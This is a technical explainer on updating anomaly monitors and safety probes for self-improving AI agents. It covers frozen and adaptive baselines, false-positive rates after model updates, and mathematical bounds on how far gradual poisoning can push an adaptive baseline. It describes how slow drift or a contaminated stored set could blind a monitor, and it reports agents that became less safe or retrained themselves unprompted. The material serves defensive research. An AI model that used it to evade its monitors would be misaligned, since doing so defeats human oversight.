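# Rebaselining Monitors for Self-Improving Agents Under the Threat of Gradual Drift

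## What a baseline is and why a self-improving agent unsettles it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, read files, and send messages. A monitor scores the agent's behavior and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Many monitors look for unusual behavior by comparing new behavior with a baseline, a stored record of normal behavior. Rebaselining means replacing or updating the baseline, the threshold, or both.

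Rebaselining becomes hard when the agent is self-improving, meaning that its prompts, memory, tools, workflow or weights change through its own activity. A frozen baseline never updates, so the monitor raises more and more alarms over acceptable changes. An adaptive baseline updates from behavior the monitor has recently accepted, which reduces these alarms but makes the monitor vulnerable to gradual drift attacks, also known as boiling-frog poisoning. In such an attack, someone shifts the agent's behavior in steps too small to raise an alarm, and the baseline adapts to these steps until the monitor scores harmful behavior as normal.

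### From behavior to an alarm

The basic design comes from computer security. Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) (Draft)*, describe detectors that hold a profile of normal behavior for each user, machine, network connection or application. The detector builds the profile by recording typical activity over a training period of days or weeks, then uses statistics to find activity that departs from it. For example, if email normally makes up 13 percent of the traffic at a network's border during working hours, a much larger share should trigger an alert. The US standards agency NIST meant the draft to replace its 2007 guide but later retired it unfinished, though its account of profiles still describes the method well.

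*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a common pattern for monitoring AI agents, in which the monitor takes the agent's behavior as a stream, reduces it to a few features that tend to move when behavior drifts, compares recent stretches with a baseline, and flags large deviations. Testers can learn how much variation is normal by running the agent many times on the same class of scenario. The resulting range holds only for that class of scenario and for the state the agent had accumulated by then, so it is hard to rely on if the agent is always accumulating state.

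Suppose an agent makes an average of 20 tool calls per task, with a standard deviation of 4, and its operators set the alarm at 32, three standard deviations above the mean. An alarm on a harmless task is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless tasks that the monitor flags. If the counts follow a normal curve, that rate is about 0.13 percent, or one task in 740. A harmful task that doesn't trigger the alarm is a false negative. If a misused agent that copies out private files alongside its work averages 34 calls per task, with the same standard deviation, the monitor flags 69 percent of those tasks, and the other 31 percent are false negatives.

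If the operators lowered the alarm threshold to 28 calls, they would catch 93 percent of the misuse, but the false-positive rate would rise to 2.3 percent. At 10,000 tasks a day, that means about 230 false alarms instead of 13 or 14. The false-positive rate and detection rate at a given threshold are together called an operating point. Scarfone and Mell note that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that many organizations accept more false positives in order to miss less. The rates at any threshold hold only as long as ordinary tasks still average about 20 calls.

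### What an agent changes when it improves itself

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) sorts self-improvement by the part of the agent that changes. An agent can retrain its model's weights. It can add to its memory, usually by distilling past attempts into lessons that it retrieves later. It can write new tools or take them from public sources, and it can rearrange its workflow, the order in which it drafts, checks and combines answers. Many agents can also rewrite their own standing instructions, which is what a changed prompt usually means. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang et al., 2026) stresses that later versions of the system inherit whatever updates it accepts, so the question is which changes to let persist.

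These changes can affect the behavior that a safety monitor is meant to watch. One of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested was a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through three rounds of software problems without any attacker involved, summarizing its strategies after each round, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this process, but only 54.4 percent afterwards, when it could see these summaries. The success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

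In models that trained on their own output, safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory, safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had received a high rating shortly before for granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A monitor for self-improving agents therefore has to handle both gradual and sudden declines.

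A before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the change is due to chance. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) ran each evolving agent beside a twin that could not modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user with 89 files of email, calendars, health and financial records, and the evolving agents could rewrite their instruction files, memory handling or tools. The evolving agents completed 47.2 percent of the final test tasks, and the twins completed 35.7 percent. Over all the task variants tried, with 3,435 attempts on each side, the evolving agents committed 1,105 safety failures and the twins 833. One evolving agent had written itself a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, where before they had been hidden by default.

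Das and colleagues searched for task sequences in which the evolving agent failed and the twin stayed safe, much as a red team would, so their counts show that such failures exist and stem from the updates. They do not estimate how often an assistant in ordinary use would fail. The finding that task completion improved while safety worsened is more useful for monitoring, because a monitor that scored only task success would have registered an improvement. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that even a full record of accepted updates can fail to reveal drift if the criterion for accepting them has changed.

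Even an agent that was not designed for self-improvement can change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, without being instructed to.

### One score, several possible causes

The users of the agent that averaged 20 calls begin to give it longer tasks. It handles them well, and its average rises to 34 with the same spread. Under the frozen baseline, the alarm is still set at 32, so it now goes off on 69 percent of tasks. This equals the earlier detection rate for misuse, but these alarms are false positives because harmless tasks now take as many calls as misuse did.

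Suppose the baseline is instead a moving average. Each accepted task moves the stored mean one-twentieth of the way toward its own call count, flagged tasks don't change it, and the alarm threshold stays 12 calls above it. If the true average jumps to 34 calls overnight, only about three in ten tasks pass at first. Each of these raises the stored mean and the threshold slightly, so more tasks pass. After roughly 50 tasks, the stored mean is near 31 and the threshold near 43. If the true average rises gradually, by a tenth of a call per task, the stored mean trails it by only about two calls, and almost no tasks trigger the alarm.

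| Change in the agent's average | Frozen baseline | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 20 to 34: alarms in the next 50 tasks | about 35 | about 13 |
| Climbs from 20 to 34 over 140 tasks: alarms during the climb | about 28 | about 1 |
| Has settled at 34: share of tasks flagged | 69% | under 0.2% |

The right-hand column looks good for the honest agent, but the misuse that averaged 34 calls now also goes unflagged more than 99% of the time. The original alarm caught it about 70% of the time. How far and how fast an opponent can push such a baseline depends on the update rule.

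Real agents' behavior does change over time. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) reported that over six months its coding agent, Claude Code, went from about 10 actions between human inputs to around 20, while the company's engineers gave it more complex work. A baseline from the start of that period would no longer have matched the pattern of use by the end.

Nobody can tell from the score alone what caused it. An average of 34 may come from longer tasks or from a habit the agent picked up from its memory, such as checking every result three times. It may also come from a saved procedure, planted by an outsider, that copies files on every run. The count is the same in each case, so the moving average adjusts to all three in the same way. Scarfone and Mell found this difficulty in ordinary networks too, where analysts often struggle to work out why an alert fired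 and whether it was accurate.

Richer scores help less than one might hope. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) conclude that a change is easier to notice than a failure. They built a monitor from many statistics of normal runs, then altered the environment in which agent-written programs operated. In three of their test domains, the monitor caught most real failures but also raised alarms in 52 to 69 percent of the altered cases in which the program still did its job.

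### Honest improvement, undirected drift and deliberate steering

The causes fall into three groups. In honest improvement, the agent does its work better or takes on more of it, and its operators would approve if they looked. This justifies a new baseline. In undirected drift, behavior worsens as a side effect of learning, and the agent needs repair. In deliberate steering, an outsider or the agent itself changes the behavior on purpose. This calls for an investigation, during which the old baseline is worth keeping as evidence.

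The evidence for undirected drift is good. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. All seven became less safe on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o.

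The longer prompt did not cause the decline, since GPT-4o's rate returned to 38 percent when the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with neutral text of the same length. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the experience, which records how to complete tasks but includes little about when to decline them. The agents did not recover as they continued to learn. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise reports failures that arose without poisoned memory or hostile instructions.

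The *SEABench* results suggest that real improvement and undirected drift often arrive in the same update. A lesson such as "gather everything relevant before answering" can help an agent complete one task and lead it to leak a medical record on the next. If an operator accepts the update into the baseline, both effects become part of it.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how an outsider could steer a self-improving agent. The attacker supplied nine of the 21 tasks in a sequence but could not see or edit the agent's library of saved skills. The researchers erased everything except that library between tasks, then gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, unsafe procedures saved earlier caused harm in those final tasks, which a clean agent had completed safely. Learning also improved performance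 on harmless work in 15 combinations, so an operator watching only useful output would have had little reason to worry. The rate of harm may not carry over to other deployments, because the attacker supplied a large share of the tasks and all four agents ran on the same underlying model.

This kind of influence builds up across sessions, and research on it is recent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the timescale of the threat and found no benchmark, as of April 2026, that tested for influence accumulating across sessions. The tests by Mao and colleagues came four months later. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that planted memories become indistinguishable from legitimate ones once the agent has adjusted its behavior to them, and that any fixed threshold for rejecting entries becomes unreliable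 as the memory changes.

Drift that the agent itself steers has the least evidence behind it. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) argues, by analogy with malware that behaves well under inspection, that an agent may change its behavior if it can infer what its overseers measure. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open problem, for both runtime monitors and agent memory, how to distinguish legitimate adaptation from hostile drift, whoever is behind it.

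### Two older fields with the same problem

Intrusion detectors and biometric systems have long had to update their references while facing opponents who gain from a bad update. Slides from SRI, which developed the intrusion detector NIDES, describe a system that compared each user's recent activity with a historical profile, updated the profile daily and gave older data less weight. The weaknesses they list include a user "slowly moving to a new norm" and one who slowly widens the range that counts as normal. Scarfone and Mell likewise warn that any detector that constantly adjusts its profile may come to include malicious activity as normal if that activity grows slowly enough.

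A biometric system stores a template, a reference such as a face image or fingerprint, and compares a person's later samples with it. Faces change over the years, so an old face template matches its owner less and less well. A system that updates the template from recent samples risks adding an impostor's samples to it. Agent monitoring has a further difficulty. The person at a biometric sensor has a definite identity, which an official can check against other documents, but when an agent has rewritten its own instructions, someone first has to decide which changes are acceptable.

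## What goes wrong when the baseline is frozen

An alarm on call counts with a frozen baseline goes off when an agent's tasks grow longer, because the agent's behavior has changed. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity can fail even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Retraining or replacing the model changes the internal activity that the same input produces, which changes the monitor's score. An agent that retrains its own weights could disturb such a monitor each time it does so.

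### A monitor that outlives its model

The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number in one layer's list by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a score for, say, how harmful a request looks, and the probe flags any request whose score reaches a threshold.

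Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of updating a model without updating its probe. They built each probe on an old model from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, then set the threshold so that 1 percent of a separate batch of harmless requests reached it. They then swapped in a newer public version of the model, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same requests again. They repeated the measurement with 1,000 random divisions of the harmless requests so that the results wouldn't depend on which requests set the threshold.

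The study has 18 test cells, each covering one model update on one dataset of requests. Most of the nine cells in the first phase cover the update from a base model, which only continues text, to a version that follows instructions. Most of the nine in the second phase cover later updates to models that already follow instructions.

In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two cells, fell to half or less in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other six. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing their first scores. Four of the ten increases are close enough to a doubling that a different split of the data could have put them below that threshold.

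The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, an open model, replaced its base version. For a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day, that means about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. The probe also detected more of the harmful requests, 79 percent instead of 40. Detection rose in all ten cells where false positives at least doubled, so the drawback there was extra work for whoever had to read the alarms.

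The next Mistral update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of the instruction-following model, had the opposite effect. False positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, and detection fell from 74 to 37 percent. An operator would have noticed only that the monitor raised fewer alarms. This happened in only one cell, so it can't show how common such failures are.

We can't tell from the two phases which kind of update does more damage, because they also differ in how the model received the requests. The first phase used plain text, while the second mostly used the chat format used for instruction-following models. Where the probe reads the model also matters. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read the model's state at the end of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's words, false positives fell to half or less in three cells and doubled in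 none. That variant also used newly selected layers, so the reading position may not be the only cause, but the direction of the failure is clearly hard to predict.

False alarms increase most on harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 such requests, including "How can I kill a Python process?" After the first Mistral update, a probe on a middle layer flagged 48 percent of them, up from 5 percent.

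Shire and Kim also fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B themselves, on one general dataset and two safety datasets. At equal amounts of training, the safety datasets pushed the safety monitor's false-positive rate five to seven times further off target, on a logarithmic scale, than the general one did. The errors were largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so an operator who checks the monitor only after large updates could miss the damage from a small one. There was only one training run for each combination of dataset and training length. One of the safety datasets also overlapped with the test requests, though the other showed the same pattern without that overlap.

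### Why the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds, so the AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold. Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

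In the 18 cells that Shire and Kim tested, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The update that multiplied false positives by fifteen lowered it from 0.917 to 0.911, and the update that halved detection lowered it from 0.978 to 0.973.

Suppose, for example, that scores for harmless requests follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One percent of them lie above 2.326, so the operators set the threshold there. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread around a mean of 2, and the threshold catches 37 percent of them. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.921, where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. The difference in means is divided by √2 because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one.

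Now an update raises every score by 1. A harmless request used to raise an alarm only if it scored 2.326 above the average, but now 1.326 is enough, and about 9.2 percent of harmless requests score that high. The AUROC stays at 0.921 because the update doesn't change the order of the scores.

| Change to every score | False positives | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
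| Raised by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.921 |
| Lowered by 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.921 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 6.0% | 67% | 0.921 |

These made-up numbers are close to the real ones. Before its update, the Mistral probe had an AUROC of 0.917 and caught 40 percent of harmful requests.

Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores could account for the new false-positive rates across 63 combinations of second-phase update and model layer. Using both measures, they could calculate the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of the combinations, compared with 73 percent using the average alone. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had moved noticeably, these figures fell to 77 and 41 percent, respectively. This method cannot predict the new rates before an update, because it needs scores from the updated model.

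Tsatsos found a similar pattern with probes trained on four base models and applied unchanged to two successors of each, one tuned for chat and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On another set of harmless but alarming requests, however, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent with the base models and 38 to 68 percent with the reasoning models. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold rather than one set for a target rate, so his figures show the direction of the change but aren't directly comparable with Shire and Kim's.

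The ranking doesn't always survive a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran 2,520 tests of frozen probes on two models. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of the tests, depending on the method. After compression, which stores the same weights less precisely, it fell that much in only 1.9 percent. Probes for personal information fared worst, and those for requests the model should refuse fared best. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found that ordinary probes lost performance after fine-tuning. Their alternative, which describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, lost less.

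Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC has dropped by 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. None of the 18 cells in Shire and Kim's main results meets either criterion. They can't say why AUROC also fell less in their fine-tuned models than in Duan's, because the models, data, tasks and amount of training all differed. Together, the two studies suggest that a fall in AUROC is a good reason to replace a probe, but that a steady AUROC is weak evidence that its threshold still works.

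Even before any update, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports two sets of probes with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At thresholds meant to allow 5 percent false positives, they detected only 64 and 72 percent of the target cases.

The same work points out that one task can give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls per task and the monitor scores each call separately. If the monitor has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each call, 18 percent of harmless tasks will raise at least one alarm. At the 9.2 percent rate from the example above, 86 percent of harmless tasks will.

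### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Measuring detection after an update requires examples of harmful behavior, but an operator can measure false positives with just the harmless examples that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim built a check that uses these examples and requires no new labels.

The operator runs the stored harmless requests through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores. Assuming the scores are normally distributed, the operator then estimates the share of harmless requests above the old threshold and divides it by the same estimate from before the update. The check raises a flag if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, the estimate rises from 1 to 9.2 percent, so the ratio is 9.2.

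Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of first-phase update and model layer. In about 103 of these, the true rate had at least doubled or fallen to half or less. They compared the check with four alternatives:

| Check | Share of damaged cases flagged | Share of other cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored requests above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
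| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence, a way to predict performance without labels | 47.9% | over 89.8% |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most damage but also flagged almost half of the cases where the rate had changed little. An operator who applied it to a self-improving agent would soon be running many pointless investigations.

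The direct count is simpler than the estimate and did about as well. It still makes mistakes because the result depends on only a few requests. With 1,000 stored requests and a rate of 1 percent, about ten lie above the threshold, and chance typically moves that number by about three. A larger stored set would help. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one agent benchmark supplied only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to set a threshold even for a 10 percent false-positive rate.

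The estimate also performed unevenly across models. For one Qwen2.5 update, which had few damaged cases, it detected only about a third of them.

### Setting the threshold again

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can use the same stored requests to set a new threshold at the score that 1 percent of the harmless requests reach under the updated model. This is a very limited kind of rebaselining, since the probe stays the same and only the threshold changes. In the example where every score rose by 1, the threshold would move from 2.326 to 3.326, which would restore both the 1 percent false-positive rate and the 37 percent detection rate.

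In the nine first-phase cells, the re-set brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 percent of harmless requests, against a target of 1 percent. It doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, because detection also depends on how well the probe separates the two groups under the new model. For the first Mistral update, detection after the re-set was 35 percent, down from 40 percent before the update. On the second dataset, it was 63 percent, down from 71. In the other cells, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

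The operator has to keep the requests themselves, because old scores don't show how the new model handles them. The requests also have to resemble the ones the monitor will receive. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which the rate stayed off target when the harmless requests came from a different population.

Makers of ordinary security software face much the same task when they retrain a detector of malicious activity and want to keep its false-positive rate steady. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method from Cisco that does this by recalibrating the scores on harmless samples. In one test, false-positive rates were within 2.3 percent of their targets for targets between 0.1 and 10 percent, and within 7.2 percent for a target of 0.01 percent. In Berlin's setting, attacks change quickly and harmless activity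 changes slowly. A self-improving agent's harmless activity may also change quickly, and then the stored samples go out of date along with the threshold.

Using recent traffic instead of a stored set, though convenient, can go wrong even without an attacker, as Shire and Kim found. They tried a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabeled requests before and after the update. It worked when 1 percent of the requests were harmful both times. When that share rose to 5 percent after the update, the method set the threshold too high. The false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and detection fell to between 21 and 32 percent.

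Another option is to adjust the model's activations instead of the threshold. Duan fitted a mapping from the updated model's activations back to the old model's, so the old probe could read them. By his AUROC-based standard, this repaired all 111 stale probes in one set of tests. Shire and Kim instead measured the false-positive rate for two such mappings. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cells with one mapping and in six with the other. Such a repair can restore the probe's ranking of examples and still produce the wrong number of alarms.

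The stored set needs protection. Shire and Kim found that contaminating 1 percent of a 1,000-request set was enough to leave the monitor flagging almost none of the harmful requests after a re-set. In some experimental conditions, half that amount caused a serious loss of detection. These results assume that an attacker can write to the set, which the study doesn't show for any real system. But an agent that can edit files on the machine where its monitor keeps the set would have that access.

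An attacker who controls the model update can also try to reduce detection for a single category of harm. Shire and Kim tested this attack on three categories, one at a time. By the rule they had fixed in advance, it succeeded for one category, in three of five training runs. In those runs, neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated false-positive rate gave any warning. The estimate uses only harmless requests, so it can't detect a loss that affects only harmful ones.

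A small set of known harmful requests that Shire and Kim had held back did reveal the loss. They scored these requests with the updated model and looked for a fall in detection within each category. This caught every successful attack, with no false alarms on clean updates. The result is encouraging but weak, because they designed the test after seeing the attack, set its threshold so that the clean updates would pass, and didn't try it against an attacker who knew about it. The test also covers only the categories that the operator thought to include.

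### Drift that a fixed baseline misses

A monitor with a frozen baseline can also raise too few alarms. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this in four simulated robots that had learned to walk or run by trial and error. Each robot had a world model, a small neural network that predicted the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. The monitor's score was the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings.

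Each test lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 steps were normal, and the monitor used them as its baseline. Hong then added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings and counted how often the monitor detected it. He tried 16 sizes of drift and three kinds of detector, with 80 runs for each condition. The first detector compared the smoothed score with its baseline average, the second measured how much the score fluctuated, and the third flagged scores above nearly all of those in the baseline.

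The monitor went from detecting the drift in almost no runs to detecting it in almost all of them over a narrow range of drift sizes. This sharp threshold appeared with every robot and every kind of detector, but its position varied. It lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step for the two-legged HalfCheetah, depending on the detector's settings, and between 0.007 and 0.012 for the one-legged Hopper. The settings predicted the threshold fairly well within a single robot, but a formula for all four robots explained only 45 percent of the variation. An operator would therefore have to measure the threshold separately for each system.

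A more accurate world model didn't help. Larger networks made smaller errors, but the detector measured each error against the baseline's normal variation, which also shrank.

The monitor missed the drift because the drift was small compared with the ordinary noise. The baseline's age can't explain the miss, since the baseline was never more than 700 steps old in these tests. But the short runs limit this result. The error in the readings kept growing, so a drift too slow to notice in 700 steps might well become visible in 7,000, which is an advantage of a frozen baseline over an adaptive one.

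Hong also tested an error that swung back and forth instead of growing, with one full swing every 100 steps. No detector flagged it at any size. In one comparison for HalfCheetah, the growing error raised the monitor's signal to 201.6 times its normal strength, while the swinging error left it at 0.8 times. That comparison favors the growing error, which could reach 700 times the size of the swinging one by the end of a run. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the largest swings reached 0.5 and went undetected, while the most sensitive settings detected growing errors that had reached only about 0.2.

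Hong attributes the blindness to upward and downward swings cancelling out. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the monitor uses squared errors, and deviations in either direction increase those. But every detector he tried had the same blindness, so anyone relying on prediction errors should take it seriously even if the cause is uncertain.

Over a range of drift sizes, the Hopper robot also fell over before any detector responded. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Much larger drifts triggered an alarm in time. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift, so the finding is about drift making falls happen sooner. A monitor that has to collect evidence first may likewise be too slow for an agent that can do serious damage in a few actions.

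More sensitive detectors can raise more false alarms. For another robot, Walker2d, the detectors already raised false alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with practically no drift. Hong also tried CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small deviations until their total crosses a limit. It raised false alarms in over 95 percent of runs without drift, because the prediction errors wandered even when nothing was wrong.

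All of this drift was synthetic. Hong added a regular error to chosen sensor readings, whereas natural changes are less regular and may affect many measurements at once. The robots were simple, the world models were small, and the drift affected what each robot sensed while its learned policy stayed fixed. A self-improving agent changes its policy, so the detection thresholds could be quite different.

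## Limits on how far an adaptive baseline can be pushed

An adaptive baseline protects less against slow drift than a frozen one does, and the size of the loss depends on the update rule. Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated this loss in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* for a simple monitor whose baseline is the average of the behavior it has accepted.

### A sphere around the average

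The monitor represents each piece of behavior as a list of numbers, or a point in space. It starts with n points from honest behavior and takes their average as the center of a sphere of fixed radius r. If a new point lies within r of the center, the monitor accepts it and updates the average. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves the average unchanged.

The attacker wants the monitor to accept a particular harmful point that lies outside the sphere. The attacker can add new points but can't edit or delete old ones. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement D, the distance the center has moved toward the harmful point, divided by the radius:

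D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Here c₀ is the original center, cᵢ is the center after i updates, and a is the unit vector pointing from c₀ toward the harmful point. If that point starts half a radius outside the sphere, the monitor will accept it once D reaches 0.5.

The moving average of tool calls in the earlier example fits this model, with each task represented by one number. Its radius is 12 calls, and its update step of one-twentieth corresponds to n = 20. Moving the mean from 20 to 34 calls is a displacement of 14/12, or about 1.17. But a task with 34 calls is only two calls over the original threshold, so the monitor would accept it once the mean had moved by two calls, a displacement of about 0.17.

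Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current center. Security engineers usually assume this because designs leak and someone who can watch the same application can estimate its normal behavior fairly well. A less informed attacker would achieve less than the bounds allow.

### Keeping every point

The oldest result concerns a monitor that never discards a point. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the result to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph. The idea came from an oversight that Nelson (2010) recalls in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. He and his colleagues had built a detector for email viruses without considering that malicious messages might get into its training data.

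An accepted point lies at most r from the center. If it becomes the k-th point added to the original n, it therefore moves the average by at most r/(n + k). Adding up these steps for i hostile points gives

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points. With 1,000 original points, moving the center by two radii takes about 6,389 hostile points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. The number rises steeply because each accepted point reduces how far the next one can move the center.

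The attacker needs even more points if the monitor retrains only occasionally. In the notation used here, Nelson's bound for T rounds of retraining is n[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1]. For the same shift of two radii, the attacker needs about 11,900 points with five rounds and 8,300 with ten. All the points in a round have to fit inside the same sphere, so the later ones can't take advantage of the movement that the earlier ones will cause.

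### What a shorter memory costs

Nelson concedes that a monitor that keeps all its data also becomes less able to follow ordinary shifts as the data accumulates, which makes it much less useful. Suppose honest behavior moves to a new level that is still inside the sphere. Moving the center 90 percent of the way there takes 9,000 new points if the average already contains 1,000, and 900,000 if it contains 100,000.

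The usual remedy is a window of fixed size. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyze most fully, each accepted point moves the center 1/n of the way toward itself, however many points came before. This is the same rule as in the tool-call example. A hostile point can now always move the center by r/n, so i of them produce a displacement of

D = i/n.

| Displacement D | Hostile points needed, keeping all data (n = 1,000) | Hostile points needed, window of 1,000 |
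|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The window also follows honest change about four times faster, covering 90 percent of a shift in about 2,300 points instead of 9,000, but an attacker needs only about a third as many hostile points for a displacement of two radii. Enlarging the window, which Kloft and Laskov suggest as a compromise, slows the attack and honest adaptation in the same proportion. A window of 10,000 would require 20,000 hostile points for the same attack and about 23,000 honest ones for the same adaptation.

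Keeping all the data is a strong defense only when the harmful behavior is far from normal. An attacker whose target lies 0.18 radii outside the sphere of normal data needs just 17 extra points, and all the real attacks Kloft and Laskov tested lay within that distance.

Choosing more carefully which point to forget doesn't help much. Dropping a random point gives the same expected displacement as the formula, and dropping the oldest leaves the monitor similarly exposed. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In their simulations, with 100 starting points, 500 hostile points and between 2 and 100 dimensions (numbers per point), the center still moved at a steady rate. The rate increased with the number of dimensions, and in high dimensions this rule was less secure than the simple one.

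### When honest points pull the average back

The bounds so far assume that every point arriving during the attack is hostile. Suppose instead that each new point is hostile with probability ν and honest otherwise, and that honest points still average out at the original center. In each update, the hostile points push the center forward by an average of ν/n radii. The honest points pull it back by an average of (1 − ν)D/n, so their pull grows as the center moves away. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives a cap on the expected displacement:

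expected D ≤ ν/(1 − ν).

If 5 percent of the points are hostile, the cap is about 0.053 radii, or 0.6 tool calls in the example. With a window of 1,000, the expected displacement reaches 61 percent of the cap after 1,000 updates and 94 percent after 3,000, then hardly moves. More time doesn't help the attacker get past the cap. This is a better guarantee than for a monitor that keeps every point, because a patient attacker who controls the data can still move that monitor's baseline any distance.

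The cap limits only the center's expected displacement, and in any one run the center varies around its expected position. For ν = 0.05 and a window of 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the cap. The attacker needs the sphere to reach the harmful point only once, so a point slightly beyond the cap isn't safe. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation of this case, the center followed the predicted curve closely, but they used a window of 100,000, which reduces the maximum standard deviation to a tenth of the value above.

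The hostile share also has to stay roughly constant. Suppose that 200 of 4,000 points (5 percent) are hostile but arrive consecutively. With a window of 1,000, the formula for full control then allows a displacement of 0.2, almost four times the cap. An operator who relies on the cap therefore needs to limit the hostile share within each window, not just the average over a month.

### Stopping updates and restoring a safe state

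The cap of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the monitor accepts every honest point even after the sphere has moved. In practice, some honest points on the far side will fall outside the sphere. The monitor flags them and leaves them out of the average, so they no longer pull the center back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second defense. If the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the monitor stops updating and returns to a saved safe state, which in their model is the original center. With this rule, the bound becomes

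expected D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

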